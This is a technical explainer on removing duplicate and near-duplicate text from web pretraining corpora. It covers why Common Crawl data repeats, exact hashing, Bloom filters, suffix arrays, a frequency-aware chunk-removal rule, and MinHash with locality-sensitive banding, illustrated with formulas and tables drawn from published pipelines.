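# Near-duplicate removal in pretraining corpora: exact matching, MinHash and semantic deduplication

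## Why web corpora contain so many copies

A pretraining corpus is the text from which a language model learns before developers adapt the model to any particular use. The model learns to predict each next token, which is a word or piece of a word from a fixed vocabulary. Developers often measure the result by the model's perplexity on text held back from training. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability that the model gave to each token. A perplexity of 20 means roughly that the model was as uncertain as if it had to pick among 20 equally likely tokens, so lower is better.

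Recent open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, train on 15 to 40 trillion tokens, as Held reports in *Curating 25 Trillion Tokens for LLM Pretraining* (2026). Most of that text comes from the web, where the same text often appears in many places. Deduplication means finding repeated text in a corpus and removing or down-weighting the extra copies. Developers deduplicate because copies waste computation and make a model more likely to memorise passages. Their methods fall into three families: exact string matching, MinHash estimates of word overlap, and comparison of embeddings, which are vectors that a neural network assigns to texts so that texts with similar content lie close together.

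### Common Crawl and its snapshots

Common Crawl is a non-profit foundation that archives the open web and lets anyone download the archive for free. Its crawler, a program that fetches pages and follows their links, produces a new snapshot about once a month. Paris, Çelikkanat and Foppiano (2026), in *Measuring What the Crawler Sees*, count more than 90 snapshots since 2013, each with 2 to 3 billion web addresses (URLs). They report that Common Crawl is the source of most open and commercial pretraining datasets, including C4, RefinedWeb, RedPajama and the web portions of the GPT and Llama training data.

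Common Crawl tries to make each snapshot a representative sample of the web, with fresh captures of popular pages, so the crawler revisits pages that the archive already holds. The latest snapshot contains 2.20 billion pages, but only 767.9 million of its URLs were new to the crawler, according to Common Crawl's *November 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026). Roughly two thirds of the captures therefore repeat a URL from an earlier snapshot or from the same one. Repeats within a single snapshot happen because of redirects. The list of pages to fetch contains each URL once, but the crawler follows redirects without checking whether it already has the target page, as the Common Crawl engineer Sebastian Nagel explained in *Pages versus URLs, and uniqueness of WAT file entries* (2017).

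Paris and colleagues modelled the web as an urn from which each crawl draws a sample and whose contents partly change between draws, then fitted the model to Common Crawl's counts for 2020 to 2025. A single uniform population did not fit. The fit improved when they assumed that about 40% of domains form a persistent core, which every crawl captures, while the rest come and go. The model is idealised, since it assumes that no core domain ever dies or goes missing, and it counts domains rather than pages. It still gives some idea of how much familiar material each extra snapshot contains.

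The revisited pages are seldom identical byte for byte. Common Crawl computes a digest of each capture with a hash function, which turns an input of any length into a short value of fixed length. The same input always gives the same value, and with a good hash function two different inputs almost never share one. When Common Crawl compares the digests in pairs of snapshots, the overlap is only about 1%, roughly the error of the estimate.

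Exact matching finds many more copies, however, when it compares the extracted text of pages instead of their code. In *CuraWeb*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) built a corpus at the Chinese company Meituan from the snapshots of 2013 to 2024. They hashed the extracted text of each page and removed exact duplicates, which reduced the corpus from 184.9 billion documents to 41.4 billion. They found more copies than a comparison of two snapshots does partly because they pooled twelve years of snapshots, over which copies accumulate. The rest of the difference probably arises because a page's date, session number or advertisements change between visits while the article stays the same.

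### From raw page to training text

Deduplication usually comes after several other processing steps, so whether two pages count as copies depends on what those steps have done to them. Common Crawl distributes each page both as the raw response from the web server (in WARC files) and as plain text (in WET files). Many developers start from the raw version, because the plain text still contains menus and advertisements, and use an extraction program such as Trafilatura or Resiliparse to pick out the main text. A small classifier then identifies each page's language, and the pipeline drops pages in unwanted languages. After that, quality filters, which are rules or classifiers, remove documents unsuitable for training, such as pages that consist mostly of symbols or that repeat their own lines.

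In *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM*, Penedo, Malartic and colleagues (2023) reported how much data remained after each stage of building an English corpus. URL blocking, extraction and language identification left 48% of the documents, mainly because about half of the web pages were not in English. Quality filtering reduced this to 23%. Deduplication then halved what remained, bringing the total removed to nearly 90% of the original material.

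Pipelines deduplicate at different stages. The Meituan team removed exact duplicates before applying its quality filters and looked for near-duplicates afterwards. *MoganBert-TR* (2026) deduplicates its Turkish corpus as the final step, one month at a time, first within the new month and then against everything collected so far. *CORTEX* (2026) compares FineWeb, DCLM, C4 and Nemotron-CC. All four identify languages and deduplicate, but C4, the oldest, does not isolate the main text of a page. Any menu left in the extracted text becomes a repeated passage for the deduplication step to find.

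### The kinds of repetition

Repeated crawling produces both exact duplicates, which are identical character for character (sometimes after normalising case and spacing), and near-duplicates, which share most of their wording. If someone corrects a figure or adds a comment on a page between two crawls, the two saved versions are near-duplicates. One page can also have several URLs. Penedo and colleagues found many pairs of URLs that led to practically the same text and differed only in a session number or a tag pointing to a reader's comment.

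News agencies sell one story to many outlets, and each outlet adds its own dateline or caption. In *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021) found two items in a benchmark of news sentences that were identical except that one opens "MINEOLA, N.Y. - New York officials say" and the other "(AP) - New York officials say". Repetition in news can differ sharply between languages. *From Zero to Hero* (2026) reports that one recipe removed 22.4% of the documents in an Armenian corpus but 0.9% of a Russian collection from the same crawler, and attributes the difference to the Armenian news ecosystem. The low Russian figure makes a software fault unlikely, but the two figures don't show how much of the Armenian duplication is syndication and how much is the same site captured again.

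Sites generate templated pages by filling the gaps in a fixed text from a database. One C4 page offers Condor flights from Halifax to Basel and another offers them from Maui to Dubrovnik, and the wording is the same except for the places, months and number of flights. Li and colleagues found the same pattern in tax-rate pages for different jurisdictions and in salary calculators for individual US states. Some of these groups of near-identical pages contained hundreds of thousands of documents.

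Boilerplate such as cookie notices, licences, footers and navigation recurs across pages that may otherwise have nothing in common. *Index SLM Technical Report* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), from the video platform Bilibili, reports that one drop-down menu of month names occurred 156,000 times in Common Crawl. Lee and colleagues counted 40,340 occurrences in C4 of a notice about downloading a desktop wallpaper.

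Quotation is hard for a program to distinguish from boilerplate, because in both cases a passage matches and the text around it does not, though a reader would treat them differently. For example, RefinedWeb contained separate articles on search rankings that each quoted the same paragraph of Google's guidelines on redirects, surrounded by the article's own commentary.

Web corpora also contain paraphrases. Two texts with nearly the same content are semantic duplicates, whether or not their words overlap. C4, for example, holds two versions of an apology from a review site, one with "high demand" and "unwavering staff" where the other has "a heavy overflow" and "unshakable staff". Lee and colleagues printed this pair because it lay almost exactly on their threshold for a match, so their method would have missed it if a few more words had been replaced with synonyms.

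A translated copy may share no words with its original. The evidence for such copies is less direct and comes from counts of n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words, characters or tokens ("read more" is a word 2-gram). *An Expanded Massive Multilingual Dataset for High-Performance Language Technologies (HPLT)* (2025) presents collections of English text paired with its equivalent in many other languages. The most frequent n-grams in the English text were very similar whichever language it was paired with, and for the largest languages they came mostly from hotel pages and legal notices. This suggests that international sites publish the same few kinds of text in many languages.

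### How much repetition there is

The best-known measurements concern C4, a corpus of about 360 million web documents that Google researchers made for their T5 model. They had already removed repeated spans of text, but in 2021 Lee and colleagues found a 61-word passage of filler about wedding design that occurred 61,036 times in the training data and 61 times in the validation set held back for testing. According to Penedo and colleagues, the Google researchers had matched spans of three sentences. The passage consists of the end of one sentence and the whole of the next, so they could miss a copy whenever the text around it varied from page to page.

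They also searched for near-duplicates and marked 3.04% of C4's training documents as such. That share is small, but a few texts were repeated extremely often. They grouped the matches into duplicate clusters, in which a chain of matches links every document to the others. Of these clusters, 1.8 million contained just two documents and only 280 contained more than 5,000. The largest contained 250,933.

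Later studies have found much higher rates of duplication in less processed collections. *What's In My Big Data?* (2023) found that about half of the documents in RedPajama were duplicates. The share in The Pile was above 60%, but its developers had repeated some sources on purpose, a practice called upsampling. *RefinedGAW* (2026) reduced 786 million documents extracted from repeated crawls of German academic websites to 111 million unique texts, a cut of 86%.

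Combining finished datasets reintroduces copies because many of the datasets derive from Common Crawl. Held describes a pool of 152 open datasets with 18.71 billion documents, from which deduplication across the whole pool removed 2.33 billion, or about 12%. These percentages depend on how many snapshots were included, how much cleaning was done first, and what the developers counted as a match, so they don't measure how repetitive the web itself is.

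### Three choices behind every method

A developer has to decide what to compare, when to call two items the same, and what to do with the surplus.

The unit of comparison can be a whole document, a paragraph or line, or a passage of any length at any position. Comparing whole documents is simplest, but it may miss a long footer shared by two pages with different articles. Comparing smaller units finds the footer but can also flag a legitimate quotation. For RealNews, a corpus of news articles, the developers compared only the first 100 characters of each article. Lee and colleagues later found two copies of a Reuters story about motorcycles in that corpus, one of which began with a photo caption. The caption was longer than 100 characters, so the two openings had nothing in common.

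The strictest test of sameness is equality, which a program can check by comparing hash values. A looser test asks what share of their n-grams two texts have in common. For embeddings the usual measure is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

Cosine similarity equals 1 when the vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Both of the looser tests require someone to choose a threshold, such as a cosine similarity of 0.95.

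Most pipelines keep one document from each cluster of copies. Penedo and colleagues kept a random one, whereas *CORTEX* keeps the earliest. Developers have more options for repeated passages. They can cut them out, which may leave a broken sentence, or drop every document in which repeated passages exceed some share of the text. They can also leave the passages in place but exclude them from the training objective, so that the model processes them without learning to predict them. Penedo and colleagues tried all three options and chose cutting, removing every occurrence of a passage, including the first. *RefinedGAW* stores each text once with a record of when, where and how often the crawler found it, so that later users can still sample texts by frequency.

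The web data for the open model in *Olmo 3* (2025) went through three deduplication passes. Hashing whole documents removed 66% of them and left 12.7 billion. Comparing whole documents with MinHash then reduced the number to 9.8 billion. The last pass cut repeated passages out of documents, so the count fell only slightly, to 9.7 billion.

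## Exact matching of documents, paragraphs and passages

### Hashing documents and URLs

A program can find exact duplicates efficiently by hashing the text of every document and looking for hash values that occur more than once. Comparing every pair of documents directly would be impractical, since the 38.7 billion web documents that reached the deduplication stage of *Olmo 3* form about 7 × 10²⁰ pairs. Hashing needs only one computation per document, followed by a sort to bring equal values together. The hash values must be long enough to make accidental matches rare. Among 13 billion distinct texts, a 64-bit hash would produce about five accidental matches, and a 128-bit hash almost certainly none.

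Comparing hashes fails to match two texts that differ by even one character. MD5, an old hash function with 128-bit values, turns the sentence "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog" into 9e107d9d372bb6826bd81d3542a419d6. Adding a full stop changes the value to e4d909c290d0fb1ca068ffaddf22cbd0. Hash functions are designed to give similar inputs unrelated values, so the two values can't be used to tell that the sentences are nearly the same.

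Normalising text before comparing it removes some small differences. CCNet, an early pipeline for Common Crawl text, converts everything to lower case and deletes special Unicode characters, according to the survey of methods in *LSHBloom* (2024). Two normalised texts still won't match if an editor has added a word to one of them.

C4 and RealNews also exclude documents whose URLs had already been seen. Matching URLs takes even less computation, but it misses a syndicated story at a second address and discards new text when a site's front page changes under the same address.

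Both teams tried to catch more copies by hashing units smaller than a whole document. C4's developers removed repeated spans of three sentences, although Lee and colleagues describe the unit as a paragraph. This method misses shorter passages when the surrounding text varies, as it did with the filler about wedding design. It also misses most of a templated page if a place name or price changes in every third sentence.

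RealNews's developers hashed only the first 100 characters of each article, so they missed copies that had a photo caption added before the story. This method can also discard different articles that start with the same text. If a site opens every article with the same long notice, all its articles have the same hash and the program keeps only one.

### Bloom filters

The RealNews developers stored their hashes in a Bloom filter, and later pipelines use the same structure on a much larger scale. A Bloom filter is a compact bit array that records which items have been seen, with no false negatives and a small rate of false positives.

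A Bloom filter starts as m bits, all 0, and k hash functions that each turn an item into one position in the array. To add an item, the program sets the bits at its k positions to 1. To look an item up, it checks those k positions. If any of them holds a 0, the item is certainly new, because adding it would have set that bit. If all of them hold a 1, the program treats the item as seen, although other items may have set those bits. Suppose k is 3, a cookie notice sets bits 2, 5 and 9, and a copyright line sets bits 1, 5 and 7. A new sentence with positions 1, 2 and 9 then looks like a repeat.

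The chance of such a false alarm follows from how full the array is. Setting one bit at random leaves any given bit untouched with probability 1 − 1/m. Adding n items sets bits kn times, so a given bit is still 0 with probability (1 − 1/m)^(kn), which is very close to e^(−kn/m). A new item causes a false alarm when all k of its bits are already 1, which has probability

ε = (1 − e^(−kn/m))^k

For a chosen ε, the array is smallest when k = −ln ε / ln 2. The number of bits per item is then

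m/n = −ln ε / (ln 2)²

For a corpus with 10 billion distinct paragraphs and a false-alarm rate of 1%, the best number of hash functions, k, is 6.6, which rounds to 7, and each paragraph needs about 9.6 bits. The whole Bloom filter takes 96 billion bits, or 12 GB, whereas a list of 128-bit hashes would take 160 GB. Neither size depends on the length of the paragraphs. Each further tenfold cut in false alarms adds 4.8 bits per item. *MAP-Neo* (2024), which describes an open Chinese and English model, used a Bloom filter with a 0.1% false-alarm rate to remove exact duplicates from its Chinese documents, which works out at 14.4 bits per document.

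Developers must set the filter's size before they know how many distinct items the corpus contains. If the 12 GB filter received 20 billion paragraphs instead of 10 billion, its false-alarm rate would reach about 16% by the end. A filter at its intended load has roughly half its bits set. *FLUX* (2026), which describes a web-data pipeline, uses the share of set bits as its main check that the filter is working.

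A Bloom filter saves memory but doesn't record where an item occurred or how often, so a program that reads the corpus once can keep only the first copy it reads. It can't select the newest copy, or treat a paragraph with two copies differently from one with two million. Dolma, an open pretraining corpus, used a Bloom filter to remove exact duplicate paragraphs.

### Removing text by its share of familiar n-grams

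A Bloom filter can also find near-duplicates if the items are n-grams instead of whole paragraphs. *DataComp-LM* (2024), a project that tests ways of building corpora from a common pool of web text, did this for its own corpus, DCLM. It modified a tool named BFF (Big Friendly Filter), which handles each document as follows:

1. Split the document into paragraphs at line breaks, and split each paragraph into tokens.
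2. Leave paragraphs of fewer than 13 tokens as they are.
3. In every other paragraph, look up each run of 13 consecutive tokens in the filter.
4. If the filter already contains more than 80% of a paragraph's 13-grams, delete the paragraph. Otherwise keep it and add its new 13-grams to the filter.
5. After the last paragraph, delete the whole document if the filter already contained more than 80% of all the 13-grams looked up.

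The 80% threshold lets BFF catch copies with small changes, but it catches edited copies of long paragraphs much more readily than those of short ones. A paragraph of 112 tokens contains 100 13-grams. Changing one token in the middle alters the 13 of them that include it, so 87% still match and BFF deletes the paragraph. Two changes far apart leave 74% matching, so BFF keeps it. In a paragraph of 40 tokens, which has 28 13-grams, a single change in the middle lowers the share to 54%, so BFF keeps that paragraph too.

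The threshold also makes the filter's false alarms almost harmless, because BFF deletes new text only when many of them occur in one place. *DataComp-LM* gives the example of a document with 100 n-grams, 60 of which have occurred before. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, BFF would delete the document only if about 20 of the other 40 n-grams were false alarms, and the probability of that is below 10⁻⁸. Consistent with this calculation, a trial on 75 billion tokens removed 20.47% of the text whether the rate was 10%, 1% or 0.1%. Tolerating some false alarms saves memory. A corpus of a trillion tokens has nearly a trillion 13-grams, and a filter for that many items takes about 1.2 TB at a rate of 1%, but 6.5 TB at a rate low enough to rule out false alarms.

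BFF compares each document with everything read so far rather than with individual documents, so it can delete a page that combines one paragraph from each of ten other pages, even if the page doesn't closely resemble any of the ten. The project chose BFF because it ran far faster than a combination of MinHash and suffix arrays and led to similar benchmark scores. *FLUX* adopted the same 80% rule to flag paragraphs and drops the whole document if it flags enough of them.

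### Suffix arrays

All the methods so far divide the text at fixed places or into pieces of fixed length. A suffix array can find a repeated passage of any length, wherever it starts. It's a sorted list of every position in a text, in alphabetical order of the text that follows. Lee and colleagues illustrate it with the word "banana", which has six suffixes, one for each starting letter. In sorted order they are:

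| Starting position | Suffix | Letters in common with the suffix above |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | a | – |
| 4 | ana | 1 |
| 2 | anana | 3 |
| 1 | banana | 0 |
| 5 | na | 0 |
| 3 | nana | 2 |

The first column, 6 4 2 1 5 3, is the suffix array. The largest number in the last column is for positions 4 and 2, where the longest repeated string, "ana", begins.

The same procedure works on a corpus. A program joins all the documents into one long sequence and sorts the positions by the suffix that starts at each one. If a passage occurs twice, both suffixes begin with it, so sorting puts them side by side or separates them only by other suffixes that begin with the same passage. The program can then read down the list once and mark every pair of neighbours that share at least their first 50 tokens. Lee and colleagues named this method ExactSubstr.

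Lee and colleagues chose a threshold of 50 tokens after measuring how often passages of different lengths repeat exactly within a dataset. Matches of fewer than 10 tokens were extremely common, as expected of ordinary phrases, and the frequency levelled off at about 10. They then inspected matches of 25 tokens by hand, found no accidental ones, and doubled the figure for safety. Other projects use different thresholds. *Olmo 3* uses 500 bytes, or roughly 80 words of English. *MAP-Neo* kept the number 50 but counts characters instead of tokens. With its tokeniser, 50 characters of English web text is only about 14 tokens, which is close to the range in which Lee and colleagues found that ordinary phrases repeat.

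The main obstacle is memory. Lee and colleagues needed 8 bytes per token for the array, or 1.5 TB for C4's 350 GB of text. They could leave the array on disk, but the text itself had to fit in memory. On a 96-core machine with 768 GB of memory, building the array took just under 12 hours, and removing the duplicates took less than another hour. Newer software is much faster; *Cascade* (Khan, 2026) indexed C4, about 198 billion tokens, in 23 minutes on a single server with one graphics processor, using 5 bytes per token. With 1 TB of main memory, that server could handle at most about 420 billion tokens. A corpus of 15 trillion tokens would need 30 TB for the text and 75 TB for the array.

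Lee and colleagues measured how much of four datasets lay in repeated passages of at least 50 tokens:

| Dataset | Average length of a text (tokens) | Training tokens in repeated passages |
|---|---|---|
| RealNews | 793 | 19.4% |
| C4 | 486 | 7.18% |
| Wiki-40B (English Wikipedia) | 768 | 2.76% |
| LM1B (single news sentences) | 32 | 0.76% |

The RealNews and C4 figures are for text that the developers had already deduplicated with their shortcuts. LM1B's low figure is misleading because about 90% of its sentences are shorter than 50 tokens, so the method misses them even when two are identical. When Lee and colleagues compared whole sentences with MinHash instead, they marked 4.86% of the training examples as near-duplicates.

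Repeated passages also remain after developers have removed near-duplicate documents. Penedo and colleagues ran ExactSubstr on RefinedWeb after MinHash, and suggested that MinHash had missed some passages because they were a small part of their document or because the document contained sections from many different sources. In *Olmo 3*, the search for repeated passages removed another 14% of the text, by bytes, after two rounds of deduplication on whole documents. Khan found a passage of 2.2 million tokens that occurs more than once in the deduplicated version of The Pile.

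### Copies in different shards

A suffix array for a whole modern corpus doesn't fit on one machine, so developers usually divide the corpus into shards and search each one separately, which misses copies in different shards. *Olmo 3* used 57 shards. If developers assign documents to shards at random, both copies of a passage that occurs twice land in the same shard with probability 1/57, so the search misses more than 98% of such pairs.

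What happens to more frequent passages depends on the rule for deleting them. *Olmo 3* keeps at least one copy in each shard, so a cookie notice with thousands of copies can still appear 57 times. Penedo and colleagues deleted every copy of a passage that the search found repeated. Under that rule a copy remains only if none of the other copies is in its shard. For a passage with C copies in N shards, the expected share that remains is

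r = (1 − 1/N)^(C−1)

*DataComp-LM* reports that RefinedWeb used 100 shards. With that many shards, 99% of copies remain when a passage occurs twice, and 37% remain when it occurs 100 times. A passage that occurs 1,000 times will probably disappear from the corpus completely.

Running a separate Bloom filter on each shard causes the same problem. When *DataComp-LM* ran BFF with a single filter, it removed 29% of the tokens from a pool of 114 billion and 46% from a pool of 569 billion, because a larger pool contains more copies of each text. For the final corpus, the project split about 70 TB of text into 100 shards and filtered each separately, so the output contains many copies that a single filter would have removed.

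Hashing avoids the problem, because a cluster of machines can group equal hash values from the whole corpus. *MAP-Neo* used this to imitate a suffix array on English text. It hashed the 50-character run starting at each character and marked all but the first occurrence of each hash for deletion. The method finds repeats at any position, but it needs about one hash per character.

### Deciding how many copies to keep

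In August 2026, Wang, Wang and colleagues at the Chinese company Tencent proposed a method that requires less computation, in *Scalable Frequency- and Length-Aware Subdocument Deduplication for Large Language Model Pretraining*. They split documents at paragraph breaks, line breaks and the ends of sentences, then merge any piece shorter than 32 characters with the text after it so that a title or list marker never stands alone. They replace numbers with a placeholder so that two copies of a template match when only a price or date differs. They then hash each chunk and count its occurrences across the whole corpus. Blocks of code stay whole and keep their numbers.

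Curators can use the counts to choose how many copies to keep. Wang and colleagues first examined a corpus, divided into lines, after MinHash had removed near-duplicate documents. They found that 54.2% of the text occurred only once, 21.8% occurred two to four times, and 11.1% occurred more than 20 times. In samples from each group, the most frequent chunks were mainly menus, licences, advertisements and automatic messages, while the less frequent ones included ordinary paragraphs, quotations and text carried over between versions of a page. Among chunks of similar frequency, long ones were more often templates or wholesale copies, and short ones included titles and common phrases that people may have written independently.

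They therefore wanted a rule that keeps most copies of rare or short repeats and few copies of frequent or long ones. They took its shape from sharding itself. Multiplying the share r above by C gives the expected number of copies that remain under the rule of deleting every copy found repeated within a shard:

g(C) = C (1 − 1/N)^(C−1)

N no longer stands for a real number of shards. It's a setting that controls how quickly the rule becomes strict, and they chose 100/3. A second factor reduces the number for longer chunks, where L is the length in characters:

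α(L) = max(0, 1 − L/512)

The number of copies to keep is then

T = ⌈1 + (g(C) − 1) α(L)⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. The formula gives these results:

| Copies in the corpus | Kept if 100 characters long | Kept if 400 characters long | Kept if 512 or longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 10 | 7 | 3 | 1 |
| 33 | 11 | 4 | 1 |
| 100 | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| 200 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

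A short chunk with 33 copies therefore keeps more of them than one with 200. Because of the rounding, the rule keeps both copies of a chunk that occurs exactly twice if the chunk has fewer than 512 characters. Finally, to limit the damage to documents, the program deletes surplus chunks only where they form an unbroken run of at least 100 characters, so the corpus can end up with more copies than T.

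Wang and colleagues tested the method on FineWeb-Edu, a corpus of web pages that a classifier had rated as educational. They trained a language model on each version of the corpus for 295 billion tokens and averaged each model's scores on eight benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics.

| Processing | Tokens left | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.28 trillion | 51.89 |
| MinHash on whole documents | 1.01 trillion | 51.51 |
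| MinHash, then suffix arrays within shards | 937 billion | 52.79 |
| MinHash, then one copy of each chunk | 800 billion | 52.14 |
| MinHash, then the new rule | 905 billion | 52.90 |
| The new rule without MinHash | not given | 52.92 |

The lead over suffix arrays is only 0.11 to 0.13 points, too small to rank the two methods when scores on single benchmarks moved by several points between settings. A close result isn't surprising, since the rule reproduces the behaviour of a sharded suffix array. The rule's advantage is that developers can adjust the number of copies without rearranging their data.

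The gap of 0.76 points over keeping one copy is more informative, because both versions divided and matched the text in the same way. It suggests that removing as much repetition as possible isn't the best policy. However, some of the gap may come from broken text rather than a lack of copies, because keeping exactly one copy means cutting out many short pieces in the last step that the full method leaves in place.

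Each model was trained on only a fraction of its corpus. For the original corpus of 6.28 trillion tokens, that fraction was about 5%, so a page with 20 copies would have appeared in training about once. This may explain why keeping every duplicate did so little harm.

In another test, on 562 billion tokens from web pages that contain code, the method removed about 11% of the text and raised the average score on five benchmarks from 37.98 to 41.40. The only baseline was no deduplication, so the result supports removing repeated passages in general more than this particular rule.

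### What cutting does to a document

Deleting a passage, unlike deleting a whole document, changes text that stays in the corpus. *MAP-Neo* used passage removal on English text but rejected it for its crawled Chinese pages. Many of those pages contained the same content several times, and text extraction had often dropped a word or two from one of the copies. Cutting out the matching parts left behind the words that were missing from the other copy. The team instead compared lines within each document and deleted a later line if it differed from an earlier one by less than a tenth of its characters.

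*Olmo 3* instead deletes short fragments stranded between two longer repeated passages, along with the passages themselves. This makes the remaining text more readable, but a fragment may be the only original text in that part of the page, such as the name in a form letter. Removing every copy of a repeated passage can also eliminate widely quoted paragraphs along with menus, so another remedy is to keep one copy. Li and colleagues at Bilibili added that option to the software of Lee and colleagues.

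Short repeated lines can be essential to a document. *DataComp-LM* gives the example of "1 stick of butter", a line found in many recipes, which BFF deletes if the minimum length is 5 tokens instead of 13. The project trained models with each setting and tested them on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. In its larger runs, the model scored 32.5 with a minimum of 5 and 44.3 with a minimum of 13, but the number of shards also differed. In smaller runs with equal shards, the scores were 26.3 and 28.7, both close to the 25 expected from guessing. The minimum of 13 scored higher in both comparisons, but the size of its effect remains uncertain.

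Lee and colleagues warned that deduplication may remove the credit for a piece of material but leave the material itself, because text that credits a source often recurs across many documents. A model could then learn the content without learning where it came from, and benchmarks might not reveal the loss. They didn't test how often this happens, and the risk depends on the minimum length of text that can be removed. A 50-token minimum protects a reporter's byline on its own but not a long licence or acknowledgement. *MAP-Neo* also hashes whole paragraphs of its English text and describes no minimum length for them, so a byline on its own line would remain in only one of the reporter's articles.

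## MinHash: estimating how much wording two documents share

Exact matching fails when small changes are scattered through a page, because they leave no long passage intact. Most pipelines therefore use MinHash, which estimates how much wording two documents share by reducing each to a short list of numbers. Broder introduced the method in *On the resemblance and containment of documents* (1997). That year, in *Syntactic Clustering of the Web*, Broder, Glassman and colleagues applied it to 30 million pages that the search engine AltaVista had collected in 1996, and found that about 12.3 million fell into groups of identical or similar documents. Language model developers later adopted the method, and Son, Kim and Lee call its modern form the de facto standard for deduplicating training data in *SEDD* (2025).

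### From a page to a set of shingles

The program first normalises the text. For example, *RefinedGAW* lowercases everything, removes punctuation and accents, and standardises numbers and spacing.

It then cuts the text into overlapping n-grams, known as shingles. With n = 4, Broder's example "a rose is a rose is a rose" contains five shingles, but only three different ones: "a rose is a", "rose is a rose" and "is a rose is". Programs usually keep one copy of each shingle, so a repeated phrase counts once. Broder also described a version that numbers the repeats, which preserved more information but ran more slowly.

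The Jaccard similarity of two documents is the number of shingles they share, divided by the number found in either. If A and B are the two sets of shingles,

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

The result is 1 if the sets are the same and 0 if they have nothing in common. Broder compares the rose sentence with "a rose is a flower which is a rose". The two share 3 of 5 single words, 3 of 6 two-word shingles and 3 of 7 three-word shingles, so J falls from 0.6 to 0.5 to 0.43 as the shingles get longer. Single words ignore word order, and longer shingles capture more of it.

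Normalisation can change J substantially. Lee and colleagues found two copies of a 17-word sentence about moving to California in 1979, one with a comma after the year. Each copy contains 13 five-word shingles. If "1979," and "1979" count as different words, five shingles in each copy have no match in the other, and J is only 8/18, or 0.44. Removing punctuation raises J to 1.

### Why minimum hashes estimate Jaccard similarity

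To summarise a document, the program applies a hash function to each of its shingles and records only the smallest value. It does this for each of k different hash functions, and the k recorded values, in a fixed order, form the document's MinHash signature. The table gives made-up hash values for the two-word shingles of the rose sentences.

| Shingle | Found in | Hash function 1 | Hash function 2 |
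|---|---|---|---|
| a rose | both | 52 | 23 |
| rose is | both | 17 | 40 |
| is a | both | 88 | 71 |
| a flower | flower sentence only | 31 | 95 |
| flower which | flower sentence only | 9 | 58 |
| which is | flower sentence only | 64 | 36 |

Under function 1, the smallest value is 17 for the rose sentence and 9 for the flower sentence, so the signatures differ there. Under function 2, the smallest value is 23 for both, so they match.

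The probability of agreement is exactly the Jaccard similarity, provided that the hash function puts the shingles in random order without ties. Consider whichever shingle in A ∪ B has the smallest value. If both documents contain it, it gives both of them their minimum, and the minima agree. If only one document contains it, that document's minimum is lower than any value in the other, and the minima differ. Every shingle in A ∪ B is equally likely to have the smallest value, so

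P(minima agree) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B| = J

For the rose sentences this is 3/6.

The share of the k positions at which two signatures agree is therefore an estimate of J. If the hash functions are independent, the number of agreements follows a binomial distribution with mean kJ and variance kJ(1 − J). Dividing by k gives an estimate with mean J and standard error

√(J(1 − J)/k)

The error doesn't depend on the length of the documents, so a signature for a book can be as short as one for a news item. Halving the error requires four times as many hash functions. *SomaliWeb v1* (2026), which describes a corpus of Somali web pages, used 64 functions, for a standard error of 0.0625 when the true Jaccard similarity is 0.5. With 112 functions and a true similarity of 0.8, the standard error is 0.038, so most estimates fall between 0.72 and 0.88. With 9,000 functions at the same similarity, it's 0.004.

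Each additional hash function requires computing another value for every shingle in the corpus, so developers have tried to make hashing faster. Son and colleagues used a function that computes each shingle's hash from the previous shingle's hash with a few arithmetic operations. With this and other changes, their software deduplicated 1.2 trillion tokens in three hours on 32 GPUs.

Broder's original version uses only one hash function and keeps the s smallest values in each document, rather than the smallest value under each of many functions. To compare two documents, a program merges their lists, takes the s smallest values of the merged list, and counts how many occur in both documents. The same argument applies to each of these values, so the expected share that occur in both is again J. Broder considered 100 values per document reasonable and 200 more than enough, requiring 300 to 800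 bytes per document.

Lee and colleagues describe the single-function version in their main text but k functions in their appendix. The matching method in the next part requires k functions because it compares signatures position by position. With k functions, the fifth value in every signature comes from the same function. With a single function, the signature is a sorted list, so one extra shingle with a low value shifts every value after it.

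### Banding

Signatures make each comparison faster but don't reduce the number of comparisons. To avoid comparing every pair of AltaVista pages, Broder and colleagues sorted the stored hash values and paired documents that shared any. A value shared by 1,000 documents produces about 500,000 pairs, so they ignored shingles found in more than 1,000 documents. They also tried combining several stored values into a "super shingle" and looking for documents that shared one. This was faster but worked poorly for short documents, which have few super shingles.

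Modern pipelines use a similar idea called banding, a form of locality-sensitive hashing (LSH). The program splits each signature into b bands of r values and groups documents that agree on every value in a band. Two documents match if they agree on at least one whole band. If their Jaccard similarity is s, the probability of a match follows in a few steps:

1. The documents agree on any one value with probability s.
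2. They agree on all r values in a band with probability s^r.
3. They disagree somewhere in that band with probability 1 − s^r.
4. They disagree somewhere in every band with probability (1 − s^r)^b.
5. They therefore agree on at least one whole band with probability

P(match) = 1 − (1 − s^r)^b

Plotted against s, this probability follows an S-shaped curve that stays near 0, rises steeply and levels off near 1. Adding values to each band makes a match harder, and adding bands gives a pair more chances. The expected number of matching bands is b × s^r, which equals 1 when

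s = (1/b)^(1/r)

Developers use this value as an approximate threshold. The probability of a match there is about 1 − 1/e, or 63%, and it rises steeply around that point rather than jumping from 0 to 1.

Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024), in *The FineWeb Datasets*, used 14 bands of 8 for FineWeb, a corpus of 15 trillion English tokens. Lee and colleagues used 450 bands of 20, and the developers of RefinedWeb copied that setting. *Olmo 3* used 26 bands of 11. *Nemotron-CC-Math* (2025), which describes a corpus of mathematical web pages, used 20 bands of 13, and *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), which describes a corpus of Polish texts from before 1918, used 8 bands of 8. The formula gives these match probabilities:

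| Setting | Hash functions | Approximate threshold | s = 0.7 | s = 0.75 | s = 0.8 | s = 0.85 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 bands of 8 | 112 | 0.72 | 56% | 77% | 92% | 99% |
| 450 bands of 20 | 9,000 | 0.74 | 30% | 76% | 99% | 100% |
| 26 bands of 11 | 286 | 0.74 | 41% | 67% | 90% | 99% |
| 20 bands of 13 | 260 | 0.79 | 18% | 38% | 68% | 92% |
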